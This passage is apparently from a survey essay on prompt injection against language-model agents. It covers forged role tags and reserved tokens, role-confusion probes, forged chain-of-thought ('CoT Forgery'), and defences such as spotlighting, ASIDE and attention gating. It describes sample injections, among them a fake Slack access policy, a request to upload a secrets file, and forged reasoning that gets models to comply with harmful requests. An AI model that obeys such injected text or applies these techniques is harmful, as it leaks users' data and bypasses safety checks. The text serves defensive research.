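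The evidence that forged tags make an injection more effective is stronger than the evidence that a forged history does. Chang and colleagues added tags without changing the words, so the tags must account for the difference in results. Their dialogues changed both the wording and the history, so the effect of the history can't be separated out, and the results varied from model to model. The round-counting test shows that a model can treat a forged turn as part of its own conversation history, but not that this history makes the next request more persuasive.

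### Typed copies and real tokens

Only the surrounding software should be able to produce a special token, but anyone who knows the token's spelling often can. The tokenizer, the program that turns text into token numbers, usually replaces the characters of a special token with its reserved number wherever they occur, even in the middle of a web page. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited 256 tokenizers from widely downloaded chat models and found this in all of them. In these models, an exact copy of a role tag therefore gets the same token number as a genuine tag.

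In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) used this quirk to separate the effect of a forged tag's wording from the effect of its reserved number. They gave open-weight models the same poisoned tool results in two encodings, one that turned each forged tag into its reserved token and one that split the same characters into several ordinary tokens. The text would look identical in a session log. Because the second encoding is longer, they also ran a control with the same number of extra tokens elsewhere in the tool result, which changed the success rate by no more than 1.7 points.

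The table gives success rates on 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wants a harmful action. In the last column, the injection uses plain labels such as "System:" instead of tags.

| Model | Reserved tokens | Same text as ordinary tokens | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

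For three of the models, the attack's success depended mostly on the reserved tokens. Qwen3-8B was the exception, apparently because its reasoning identified the start of a new turn from the text. When the team suppressed that reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to 35.8% with ordinary tokens and rose slightly with reserved tokens.

Deng and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion from a similar test on Qwen3-8B. Splitting the tags into single characters lowered the probability of the harmful tool call only from 100% to 99.99%, so they inferred that the tag-like form mattered more than the special tokens. Zhan and colleagues reply that this test used only cases where the probability was already close to 100%, which would hide a smaller effect. When they split the tags the same way on a broader set of cases, the attacker's score fell by 54 points. They also reproduced the near-zero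 effect by scoring their own Qwen3-8B data as Deng and colleagues had, which makes their explanation convincing.

The reserved tokens probably influence models because of chat training. They appear there only at genuine boundaries, so a model can learn that they mark the start of a new turn with instructions in it. The team compared three pairs of models, each with one model from before this training and one from after, and in every pair the trained model gave reserved tokens more weight.

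Another experiment changed only the vector, or list of numbers, that represents each forged tag inside the model. Replacing it with the vector of an unrelated special token left the attack at or near full strength on both models tested. On Llama-3.1, even the vector of the nearest ordinary token worked as well as the original. A model may therefore respond to a range of similar vectors, not only to that of the exact tag.

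*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence for some closed models. It describes a program that attacks agents and writes notes on what it learns. According to those notes, when the program typed imitations of the control tokens that mark turns, GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano treated them as a new user turn, while Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded them. The program inferred this from which of its own attacks worked, so the findings still need a controlled test.

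### Reserving the marks for the software

The obvious response is to let only the surrounding software use the real delimiters and to remove them from all outside text. *StruQ* (Chen et al., 2024) proposed a method that puts instructions and data in separate channels, filters the delimiters out of the data, and trains the model to obey only the instruction channel. The training is necessary because, as *LTBD* (2026) points out, separating the two does not by itself make a model respect the boundary. *LTBD* proposes a lighter successor that leaves the model unchanged and trains only the vectors of the four delimiters that open and close the trusted and untrusted regions.

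Many developers rely on a simpler measure, a tokenizer option that encodes special tokens in outside text as ordinary ones. It covers only the tokens that a model's developer has declared special, which often exclude the tags for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Agents depend on these tags to separate tool output from everything else. With the option switched on, Yang and colleagues could still forge at least one tag in 56.6% of the tokenizers. Zhan and colleagues found the same gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations.

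Web tools can also give developers a false sense of security. Handlebars, which fills in page templates, can replace angle brackets with harmless codes to protect web pages against a different kind of injection. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) questions whether this also protects a prompt. In Deng and colleagues' test on Qwen3-8B, such codes lowered the probability of the harmful call to 46.29%, which is still far too high.

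Deleting role tags from outside text is safer but damages legitimate documents. A programmer may well want an agent to examine a log full of them. Yang and colleagues wrote 200 questions about such text, with tasks such as copying it or counting the tags. With the tags deleted, models answered 2.2% correctly. Their own method, nameless tokenization, keeps every character but stops the tokenizer from turning any text into a reserved token. The software inserts the reserved token numbers directly instead. With this method, the models answered 59.9% correctly, compared with 8.5% under standard tokenization.

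Nameless tokenization guarantees that nothing an outsider writes can become a real role tag. In Goffman's terms, only the software can then produce a genuine bracket.

### Why lookalikes still get through

A filter checks text against a list of exact turn markers or a predefined pattern. The model has instead learned from examples what the start of a turn looks like, and it responds to some degree to anything similar. An attacker therefore needs a marker that gets past the filter but still looks enough like a real one to affect the model.

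Yang and colleagues tested this with misspelled tags on five open-weight models, mostly placing the injection in text supplied by a user instead of a tool result. The attacker tried to make the model output a fixed phrase. An order without tags succeeded in 62.5% of cases. Putting exact copies of the real tags before the order raised the success rate to 99.9%, and misspelled tags raised it to 93.0%. Deleting, masking or re-encoding real tags did not change the rate for misspelled tags, because that text contained no real ones. Under nameless tokenization, exact copies still succeeded in 92.8% of cases.

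These results seem to conflict with those of Zhan and colleagues, who found that reserved tokens accounted for most of the effect on three of four models. The difference probably lies in how strongly the model resists the attack. When Yang and colleagues added a warning to treat the user's text as data, Llama-3.1-8B followed the order in only 4.1% of cases when it appeared alone, but in 98.3% when it appeared in a forged user turn. Nameless tokenization reduced the success rate of forged user turns to 50.0%. Reserving the marks therefore helps most when the prompt already gives the model some reason to distrust the text, and it may do harm in other cases. Without the warning, nameless tokenization raised the average success rate of forged system messages from 46.9% to 68.0%.

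A forged tag has to resemble a real one to the model, which can differ from how it looks to a person. Chang and colleagues changed a tenth of the characters in their tags at random, and despite the obvious misspellings, the attack still beat the plain order on all three models they tried. When they instead replaced the letters with characters from other alphabets that look the same on a screen, success against Qwen3-235B on AgentDojo fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, no better than the plain order.

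Attackers can also search systematically for substitutes for the reserved marks. As a defence, Zhan and colleagues encoded every reserved mark as ordinary tokens, then tried between 115 and 133 other spellings on each model. The best spelling brought the attack's success rate back up to 92.2% on Llama-3.1, against 98.0% without the defence, and to 70.4% on GLM-4.5, against 72.0%. For three of the four models, the best spelling replaced each tag with an ordinary token whose vector was close to the tag's own. The same search would be harder on a closed model, because it used vectors that anyone can inspect in open-weight models like these.

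Longer lists catch more imitations but have the same weakness. The assistant software *enclawed* (2026) looks for lines in outside text that start with labels such as "user:" and marks them as quoted content. Its documentation does not promise a complete defence, and an attacker could omit the labels and imitate only a user's style.

Gamson's point about evidence applies to role tags. A sign that is hard to fake protects only an observer who requires it. The software can make real role tags almost impossible to forge, but this helps little if the model also treats easily made imitations as real.

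Some successors to StruQ try to make the model reject forged tags by marking all of the text as instruction or data, whereas role tags mark only the boundaries. Yang and colleagues tested two such methods, instructional segment embedding and ASIDE, on versions of a single base model. Attacks with misspelled tags succeeded in 74.0% of cases with neither method, 5.4% with instructional segment embedding and 0.3% with ASIDE. The ASIDE version was also 11.4 points less accurate on harmless tasks, and the researchers didn't try attacks designed to defeat either method.

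## Text that claims or seems to come from the user

An attacker does not need role tags. The hotel's page might contain the sentence "The following text is from the user" and then the request for a passport scan, or only the request, worded as a traveller would write it. A filter for turn markers would find nothing to remove. According to Ye and colleagues, such text can still work because models judge who is speaking mostly by style and other cues that an attacker controls, and only slightly by the tags. They use the term "role confusion" for cases where a model internally treats text as coming from a role other than the one its tag states.

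### How a role probe works

An agent's behaviour alone can't reveal role confusion, since the agent might recognize a request as web text and carry it out anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore examined activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. They used a role probe, a simple classifier that infers from these numbers which role the model assigns to a token.

Training a probe on ordinary conversations would be misleading. Text in user tags nearly always sounds like a user as well, so the probe might learn to recognise questions and requests and learn nothing about tags. The team avoided this by keeping the text constant and changing only the tags:

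1. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from two large collections of web text, with no chat or instruction data in them.
2. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped them in the model's own tags for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text.
3. They ran all 1,250 copies through the model and recorded the activations of every token in the passages, leaving out the tags themselves.
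4. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to name the role from the activations.

The classifier has a list of weights w and a constant b for each role. It turns a token's activations h into a probability for role r:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

For each token, the probabilities of all the roles add to 1. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role the token's Userness, and define Toolness, Systemness and Assistantness in the same way. The score for a longer text is the average over its tokens, usually at a middle layer.

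Position could also have revealed a text's role. Some templates put the reasoning and the final answer in one message, so the final answer always comes after the reasoning. The team added random filler before the text of the other roles to even out the positions.

Because the five copies of a passage are identical apart from their tags, the probe can only learn what the tags do to the activations. The team then tested it on a new text, a short chat with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the user's words averaged 74% Userness and the assistant's answers 96% Assistantness. Without tags, the figures were 75% and 92%. When the team put the whole chat inside one pair of user tags, the assistant's answers still scored 92% Assistantness and only 1% Userness. The probe was responding to style even though it was trained only on the effect of tags, which suggests that the model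 represents a role's tag and its typical style in much the same way.

### User-style text under tool tags

One chat about tomatoes is weak evidence, so the team repeated the test on four open-weight models with 200 conversations from two public collections. They kept the human messages and had each model write its own replies. Then they measured the Userness of the human messages twice, once with correct tags and once with the whole conversation inside tool tags, as if an agent had fetched it from a website. If tags determined the role, Userness should have dropped to about zero in the second condition.

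| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness fell by only 3 to 12 points. The wrong tags had even less effect on the models' own replies, which kept 85 to 98% Assistantness. The pattern held through the layers of all four models, so the tags did not regain their influence later in the computation.

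The tags still had some effect, however, so these figures don't fully support the paper's claim that sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one. Style can also outweigh the tags unusually easily when a tool result contains an entire chat, because nothing around the chat resembles a web page. The team ran 100 other attacks in which they hid a command, along with forged reasoning, in the code of a Wikipedia page. The command averaged 51.1% Userness and 32.5% Toolness, so the model still represented it more as a user's words than as tool output, but by a much smaller margin.

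High Userness doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed either. In the table, gpt-oss-120b scored nearly as high as gpt-oss-20b, but only gpt-oss-20b uploaded the secrets file in more than 2% of the plain attacks described earlier.

### One command in 212 wrappers

To test whether Userness is related to success, Ye and colleagues needed to vary it without changing the attacker's request. They wrote a single command instructing the agent to find any hidden file of secrets in its working directory, upload it to a public website and not stop to ask for guidance. They then wrote 212 templates to put around the command.

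Seventy-three of these templates stated in plain words where the text came from. Another 42 used message headers from the chat templates of 14 other models, and 67 were variants with changes to details such as capitalization or spacing. The remaining 30 were controls that surrounded the command with filler or ordinary web code and didn't indicate a role.

For each of 1,000 attempts, the team picked a template and one of ten Wikipedia articles at random, wrapped the command in the template, and hid it in the article. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to read the page and summarise it in two or three sentences. They measured Userness only on the words of the command, which were the same in every attempt.

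The wrappers changed how the model represented those words. Templates that named the user as the source were 24% of the set but made up all of the top 5% for Userness. The highest-ranked template used another model family's header for a user message. Templates that presented the command as a tool call or tool result ranked near the bottom. The success rate was 2% in the band of attempts with the lowest Userness and rose almost steadily to 70% in the highest band.

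Every attempt made the same request, which rules out two explanations for why some templates succeeded much more often than others. The difference can't come from some requests being more persuasive or less alarming. A model may also have learned in training to refuse uploads of secret files because they are a common attack, but that would lower the success rate of all the templates.

A template might also work for reasons unrelated to the perceived speaker. A command presented as a tool result looks like a record of something already done, while one under a message header looks like a task still to be done. Some templates may also more closely resemble attacks from the model's training. If such properties correlate with Userness, Userness will predict success without causing it.

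One version of this objection is that templates naming the user are simply better attacks. To check this, the team fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of success, and included the role each template declared. Userness still predicted success, and a rise of ten percentage points multiplied the estimated odds by about 1.8. This makes a link between perceived role and success more plausible, but the regression can't account for layout differences that the declared role doesn't capture. A direct test would change the role signal inside the model without changing the text. The experiment also used only one command and one small model, the weakest in the team's earlier agent test.

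### Notices from the system or a developer

System messages outrank user messages, but Ye and colleagues found a reason to doubt that an attacker gains more by posing as the system. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, with correct tags, at token 100. Untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100% Systemness, and the score then fell almost continuously. The real system prompt scored about 5%, much like the untagged words just before it. When they put the prompt at the start instead, its Systemness was high at first but fell quickly.

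The probes' training data did not link roles to position, so the model itself seems to have learned to treat whatever comes first as system text. This may help explain an earlier finding that models follow system prompts less reliably as the prompts get longer.

Tool output never comes first in a session. In the hotel session, it follows the travel company's rules, the user's request, the model's reasoning and a tool call. A forged system message on the hotel's page would therefore gain little Systemness, even with perfect tags, and the attacker would probably do better to imitate the user. The same effect could hurt the travel company if it repeated its safety rules in system tags after each web page, because the model might represent the reminder as no more official than the page.

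All of these results come from one model, and Ye and colleagues caution that system-prompt training varies greatly between models. Their test also measured the model's internal representation, not whether it obeyed the late system message. They did relate the two in 160 prompts where a system instruction conflicted with a user instruction. The ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted which instruction the model would follow with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens.

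Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, provide some outside evidence on system-like injections. They adapted role probes to two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and measured the Systemness of 2,000 injected texts on each. They scored the probe by how often a randomly chosen attack had higher Systemness than a randomly chosen harmless text. On Qwen, this happened 82.2% of the time for attacks that succeeded and 63.1% for those that failed. On Gemma, the difference was much smaller, with rates of 80.2% and 75.7%.

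Successful injections thus tended to look more like system text to these models. But Gupta and Tembey call their adaptation exploratory, and their set-up may have favoured the result. They placed the outside text in the user's message, after a one-sentence system prompt, so an injection in a short document would come fairly near the beginning of the input, where Ye and colleagues found high Systemness in text of any kind.

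Forged system messages can succeed, as they did in the tests by Yang and colleagues. But the model doesn't have to represent the forgery as system text for this to happen. It could treat the text as a user's words or as an instruction of no particular origin.

Some official-looking injections don't need a high rank. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on twelve published defences, one of which repeats the user's request after the tool output. One injection that got past this defence began with a heading in capitals about an enforced access policy. It told the agent that posting to certain Slack channels on its user's behalf required a one-time validation, and that the agent should first invite a stranger to the workspace and add him to the general channel.

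This notice presents the attacker's task as a step towards completing the user's task, so repeating the user's request only gives the agent another reason to comply. A genuine permission error from Slack would also reach the agent as tool output. The notice can therefore deceive a model that knows which channel the text came through, because the lie is about who wrote the text and what the task requires.

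Notes that appear to come from a developer are similar. One support ticket in Gupta and Tembey's collection contains a "Note to AI processor" with an instruction to treat the ticket as configuration instead of content to summarise, followed by a request for the system prompt and for ways round the content filters. Little is known about how models represent such notes internally. Ye and colleagues' probes have no developer class, and their regression on the 212 templates covers only text that claims to come from a user, a tool or an assistant.

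### Signs of the speaker that anyone can produce

All the cues in these experiments, even the plain sentence "The following text is from the user", are connectives in Goffman's sense. In a novel, "he said" works because the reader accepts the narrator's word about who is speaking. On the hotel's page, the attacker has the narrator's role and can attribute text to the user.

An agent needs the connectives in a tool result to tell who is speaking, so it can't solve this problem by ignoring them all. To summarise an interview or follow an email thread, it has to notice whose name is attached to each answer or message. But it needs to treat these signs as part of the document, so that a line labelled "user" tells it only what somebody wrote on the page. A theatre audience does this when an actor shouts for the police, because the edge of the stage clearly brackets the play. On this reading, the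 tool tags in Ye and colleagues' tests were too weak a bracket to keep the connectives inside the document.

Style is an especially poor connective. A signature belongs to one person and a forger has to copy it, but any polite request for a hotel booking sounds like it came from a customer. By Gamson's standard, style should count for almost nothing.

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) compare prompt injection to a weakness in early telephone networks, which sent control tones along the same line as callers' voices. The tones used separate frequencies so that voices wouldn't trigger them by accident, but people who learned to produce the tones could make free long-distance calls, a practice known as phone phreaking. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Hines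 and colleagues saw no straightforward way to do this with the language models of the time, so they tried to make the source of each passage more obvious within the text.

### Spotlighting

Spotlighting changes outside text before the model receives it, and the system prompt describes the change. The simplest form, delimiting, puts symbols such as double angle brackets around the text and adds an instruction not to obey anything between them. Datamarking inserts a marker throughout the text. With a caret in place of each space, the hotel's opening line might read "Breakfast^is^served^until^ten". Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read without separate decoding.

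The team tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injection that told the model to drop its task and return a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters cut the attack success rate from roughly 60% to about 30%. Datamarking cut it from around 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0%. Datamarking didn't harm performance on four ordinary language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse, but GPT-4 still performed well.

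Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the symbols can type them and make the document appear to end. They also note that an attack written without spaces would escape a simple form of datamarking. To strengthen datamarking, they suggest choosing a new random marker for each request and inserting it at random places. If the marker has k characters drawn from a set of N, an attacker has one chance in N^k of guessing it. ROT13, a code that shifts each letter thirteen places, is also unsafe, because an attacker can write gibberish that the defender's software turns into a clear command.

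An attacker who can't guess the marker can still look for words that work despite it. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks against spotlighting and against repeating the user's request, they found success rates as low as 1%. When they used a program that kept rewriting the attack in response to the results, the rate rose above 95% against both defenses. People in a public competition also produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, but we can't calculate a success rate without the number of attempts.

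It is less clear which form of spotlighting failed. Nasr and colleagues describe it as putting special delimiters around trusted text, while Hines and colleagues mark the untrusted text and reject delimiters. If the test used only delimiters, its result is weak evidence about random datamarking. The test does show that fixed attacks can make a weak defence look almost perfect, and the original study used fixed, very simple keyword injections.

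*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes an open challenge in which entrants tried to make an email assistant send messages. It reports that almost no attack worked on the small model Phi-3 when spotlighting was on and the context was long, but suggests that Phi-3 may have failed to process the complicated formatting, in which case it would not have obeyed the injections anyway. GPT-4o-mini remained useful with spotlighting, and at the level with a short context the defence seemed to help it more than it helped Phi-3.

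### Putting the source inside the model

Spotlighting still marks the source within the text, and the model has to apply a written rule about what the marking means. Other methods pass the source to the model separately. The surrounding software already tracks which tokens came from a tool, so it can label each token with its source, and nothing the attacker types can change that label.

Instructional segment embedding, one of the methods Yang and colleagues tested against misspelled tags, adds a learned vector to each token according to its role. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a rotation instead. A model first converts each token into a vector. For tokens that are data, ASIDE rotates each successive pair of numbers in this vector by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "send" then has one vector in the user's request and a different one on the hotel's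 page. The model needs further training to use the difference, but the team trained it only on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks.

They applied this to six models and compared them with versions trained the same way but with ordinary vectors, special delimiters and a prompt explaining which text was data. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Results varied greatly by model. On the second set, attack success fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B, though the 47.0% figure changed a lot between training runs, and only from 43.3% to 41.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Segment embedding did little better than ordinary vectors on average.

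The team also trained classifiers to distinguish instructions from data by their activations. The classifiers became reliable only after several layers with ordinary vectors, but with ASIDE they were perfect from the start and stayed the most accurate throughout. The advantage of segment embedding faded in later layers. So the ordinary models carried some information about the source, as the small effect of the tags in Ye and colleagues' test also suggests, but didn't use it consistently.

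One of the ASIDE experiments comes close to the direct test that the 212 templates lacked. Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words in a trained ASIDE model the vectors for instructions instead of those for data. The text stayed the same, but the model carried out the injection almost twice as often. In this model, then, the internal signal of source affects obedience. The result doesn't prove that Userness has the same effect in an ordinary model, because ASIDE builds in a signal that ordinary models lack.

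These methods are hard to compare. *Semantic Overlays* (2026), which proposes source annotations that leave a model's weights unchanged, points out that ASIDE starts from models without chat training, so the fairest measure is each method's improvement over its own baseline. It also notes that segment embedding beats ASIDE against direct injections on Qwen3 8B. On one set of these injections, attacks succeeded in 19.8% of cases with segment embedding and 22.4% with ASIDE.

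A greater problem is that Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges, while agents work over many turns. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b and found that the modified model rarely produced usable tool calls. It completed only 10% of the tasks on AgentDojo and almost none on three other agent benchmarks, so it would be impractical to deploy as an agent, even though being unable to call tools would protect it from most injections.

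Their own method works on attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. The software labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. Each head learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each label, applies it to its attention weights, and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a head gives equal attention to the user's request and to an injected command. If its multipliers are 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request ends up with 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the attention. Other heads can still attend to the web page normally, so the agent can still summarise it.

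For gpt-oss-20b, this adds only 18,432 trained parameters. Shilov and colleagues tested it with an attacker model that learned by trial and error to rewrite injections. The best version of this attacker succeeded in 97% of cases against the unprotected model, 85% against one trained with SecAlign, and 10% against the gated one. SecAlign teaches models to prefer the user's instruction. On Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 99% with no protection, 82% with SecAlign and 1% with gating. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed.

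The 10% figure may be too low. The attacker trained directly against the gated model succeeded so rarely that it had little to learn from, and one trained against SecAlign did better. An attacker with full access to the gated model's weights reached a 50% success rate, though it needed about three times as much computation as it did against the unprotected model.

This weakens a claim in *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), which also has the application label every token with its origin. The paper reports that the labels cut the success of two attacks with full access to the model by more than a factor of ten, and attributes this to the design itself, since no choice of words can change a token's label. Attackers indeed can't change the labels this way, but they don't need to. The model must still read labelled text to do its job, and the attack on the gated model found words that influenced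 it anyway.

Persistent attackers can also succeed against large commercial models. The attacker that Shilov and colleagues trained against GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 36% of cases. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used language models to attack one another and found Gemini 4 Argon the most robust. When the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, the target resisted 87% of attacks at 150 queries, but only 66% at the full budget.

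Even a perfect source label would only partly defend against the fake Slack policy. The label would show that the notice came from a tool, but so would a real notice, and the agent would still have to decide whether to believe it. A strict division between instructions and data also suits only some tasks. Shilov and colleagues intend theirs for material such as a page to summarise, where nothing in the text should direct the agent. A README file that an agent is supposed to follow would need a trusted label, which would also cover anything an attacker had added to the file.

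## Forged reasoning that the model takes for its own

An attacker who edits the hotel's page can also imitate the agent itself. After the forged request for a passport scan, the attacker might add a paragraph written like the agent's private reasoning, in which the agent seems to conclude that sending the scan is fine because hotels often need identification before check-in. Ye and colleagues call this attack CoT Forgery, after "chain of thought", the usual name for the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They developed it in late 2025 for an OpenAI contest to find weaknesses in models, and won.

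### Why a model acts on its own reasoning

Apart from its weights, a model can keep a conclusion only in the text in front of it. Suppose the user asks the hotel agent whether she can have breakfast and still catch a train at 10:15. The agent reasons that the station is twenty minutes away, so she must leave by 9:55 and should come down by nine. When it writes the answer, it reads that conclusion back and uses it without working everything out again, since otherwise the reasoning would have been useless. In their write-up of the paper, Ye and colleagues say that models therefore give reasoning "a kind of blanket trust".

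Reasoning also differs in style from other text. Before reasoning had its own role, users asked models to think step by step and got the reasoning and the answer in one message. Training that message involved conflicting goals, because a good answer is short and clean, while good reasoning may wander and run into dead ends. Developers therefore separated the two, which let reasoning develop its own style.

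In OpenAI's reasoning models of the time, that style was terse, with a characteristic vocabulary and a lot of discussion of safety rules. The team thinks the style probably came from deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model to reason about safety policies before it responds. Such a model does much of its safety checking in its reasoning, so anyone who can forge the reasoning can also forge the safety check.

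### The attack in a chat and on a web page

The team first tried the attack in ordinary chats, using StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests. For each request, a second language model wrote a paragraph in the target's reasoning style that concluded the request was allowed. The team sent both in a single user message. They didn't use the target's weights or revise messages that failed.

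The six OpenAI models tested complied with 0 to 4% of the requests without the forged paragraph. With it, the success rate rose above 80% on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and to between 17% and 52% on the three sizes of GPT-5. Tom's Hardware's *AI models handed over a cocaine recipe* (2026) reports roughly 60% across every model tested. That figure is an average, and none of the six models scored between 52% and 80%.

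In the agent test described earlier, most models tried to send away a file of secrets in no more than 2% of cases when a web page contained a hidden fake user command, while gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. A second version of each of the 100 pages added a paragraph of forged reasoning to the command, and the attack then succeeded in 56 to 70% of cases on every model. These figures count all attempts, whether or not the file arrived.

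In one session the paper reproduces, the user warned the agent not to run any malicious commands it found in the page. The agent read the page and noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, but then followed the forged reasoning and sent the file.

The added paragraph clearly made the difference, but the success rates fit two explanations. The model may have identified the argument as someone else's and been persuaded by it, or it may have mistaken the argument for its own conclusion.

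### Bad arguments in the right style

To test whether the forgeries worked by persuasion, the team had the second model base its forged reasoning on absurd conditions, such as the user having a lucky coin, a dog or a green shirt. Absurd arguments should be less persuasive than sensible ones, but these forgeries succeeded in 60% of cases, compared with 63% for plausible ones, and did slightly better on some models.

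This is strong evidence that the models weren't evaluating the argument, since hardly anyone would accept that a green shirt makes it all right to explain cocaine synthesis. But it doesn't quite rule out an effect of content, because the absurd versions still contained a rule and a conclusion that the user met its condition. A model might respond to any text of that form, whoever appeared to have written it.

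In the team's other experiment, the second model rewrote each forgery in a more normal style, with instructions to preserve the content. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. If the forgeries had worked because their arguments were convincing, the plainer versions should have worked too. The remaining 10% is higher than the rate for the bare requests, so the arguments may have contributed a little.

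One objection is that rewording changes more than who appears to be speaking. Claims in ordinary language that some policy permits a harmful request are a familiar kind of jailbreak, and safety training may have taught the models to refuse them. The reasoning style may therefore have worked because it made a known attack look unfamiliar. The model's internal representation of the text and the results of changing only part of the style help test this objection.

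### What the role probes measured

Ye and colleagues used their role probes to measure what they call CoTness, the probability that the model represents a token as its own reasoning. In the chat about tomatoes, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole chat inside user tags.

They then measured the StrongREJECT attacks on the same model. The forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness and only 3% Userness, although it arrived in a user message. The model's genuine reasoning averaged 68% CoTness. The team attributes this difference to the forger using the typical features of the style more densely than the model does. After rewording, the forgeries dropped to 29% CoTness and rose to 63% Userness, so the model now represented them mostly as user text.

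The CoTness of a forgery started low and rose as the model read more of it. The team suggests that long jailbreaks may work partly by giving this confusion time to build, but they didn't test the idea.

In the agent test, forged reasoning in the web pages averaged 84% CoTness and 11% Toolness, while the command next to it leaned towards Userness. To the agent, the injected text therefore resembled a request from its user and a decision of its own.

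CoTness also predicted success. When the team sorted 626 original and reworded forgeries by CoTness, success rose from 9% in the lowest band to 90% in the highest. But half of these texts were the reworded versions, so this partly repeats the earlier comparison. A finer test, in which the team altered one feature of the style at a time, is more informative:

| Change to the forgery | CoTness | Attack success |
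|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Different pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One typical phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure made normal | 42% | 26% |
| Complete rewording | 20% | 10% |

Replacing a two-word phrase lowered success by 19 points. Such a small edit seems unlikely to turn an unfamiliar attack into a familiar one, which counts against the objection about known jailbreaks.

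The order of the table's rows is probably more reliable than the exact values. The table gives gpt-oss-20b a starting success rate of 61%, but elsewhere the paper gives a rate of over 80% for that model. The table also gives completely reworded text a CoTness of 20%, compared with 29% in the larger test.

As with Userness, the link between CoTness and success doesn't prove that CoTness causes compliance. But a mistake about the source explains the results much better than persuasion does. In their write-up, Ye and colleagues also say, without giving figures, that most jailbreaks work less well as the request becomes more extreme, because the model resists more, and that forged reasoning doesn't have this weakness.

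### Other models and later ones

The team measured attack rates on more models than it tested the explanation on. The CoTness readings for the StrongREJECT attacks come from gpt-oss-20b alone, and the team's comparison of four open models measured only user-style and assistant-style text. According to the write-up, gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles especially well, while many other models lack such a clear internal direction for reasoning. The same probe might therefore be less informative on those models, even if the attack works on them.

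The attack also works on other developers' models. Without modification, it succeeded in 92% of cases on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on MiniMax-M2. The paper gives only the success rates for these three models, with no absurd or reworded versions for comparison.

All the models in these tests date from 2025. By June 2026, Ye and colleagues wrote that the leading closed models could mostly resist the attack. The models seemed to do this by detecting that the forged text didn't sound like their own thinking, while still misidentifying its role. The team considers this a safety problem in itself, because a model that distrusts reasoning-like text must also distrust its real reasoning. They published no success rates for these later models, so it's unclear how much resistance has improved or whether a closer imitation would work.

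The write-up also cites a paper from May 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.5 still failed against 11% of a set of automated injections and GPT-5.4 against 25%. Those results concern prompt injection in general and don't show how either model handles forged reasoning.

The experiments indicate that the models tested were bad at distinguishing their own privileged text from untrusted input. Willison (2026), commenting on the research that June, made the broader claim that it confirmed models can't make this distinction. The ASIDE results described earlier suggest that a different design can give a model a more usable signal of where text came from.

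### When the judgement itself is forged

A person inside one of Goffman's fabrications normally keeps his private judgement. The deceiver can control what the victim sees and hears, but has to rely on the victim to draw the wrong conclusion. In a passage from *Strategic Interaction* that Manning quotes, Goffman describes the target of a deception as "someone who assesses the environment and might profitably be led into a wrong assessment".

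This reliance on the victim is a weakness for the deceiver. The Austrian phone buyer who found a rear light in his parcel made up his own excuses for the seller, and he could have stopped at any time. A swindler also has to keep his story reasonably sensible, because a silly detail may start the victim thinking.

Forged reasoning removes much of this weakness. The text already contains a wrong conclusion that the model appears to have reached by itself, so the attacker doesn't need to lead the model to one.

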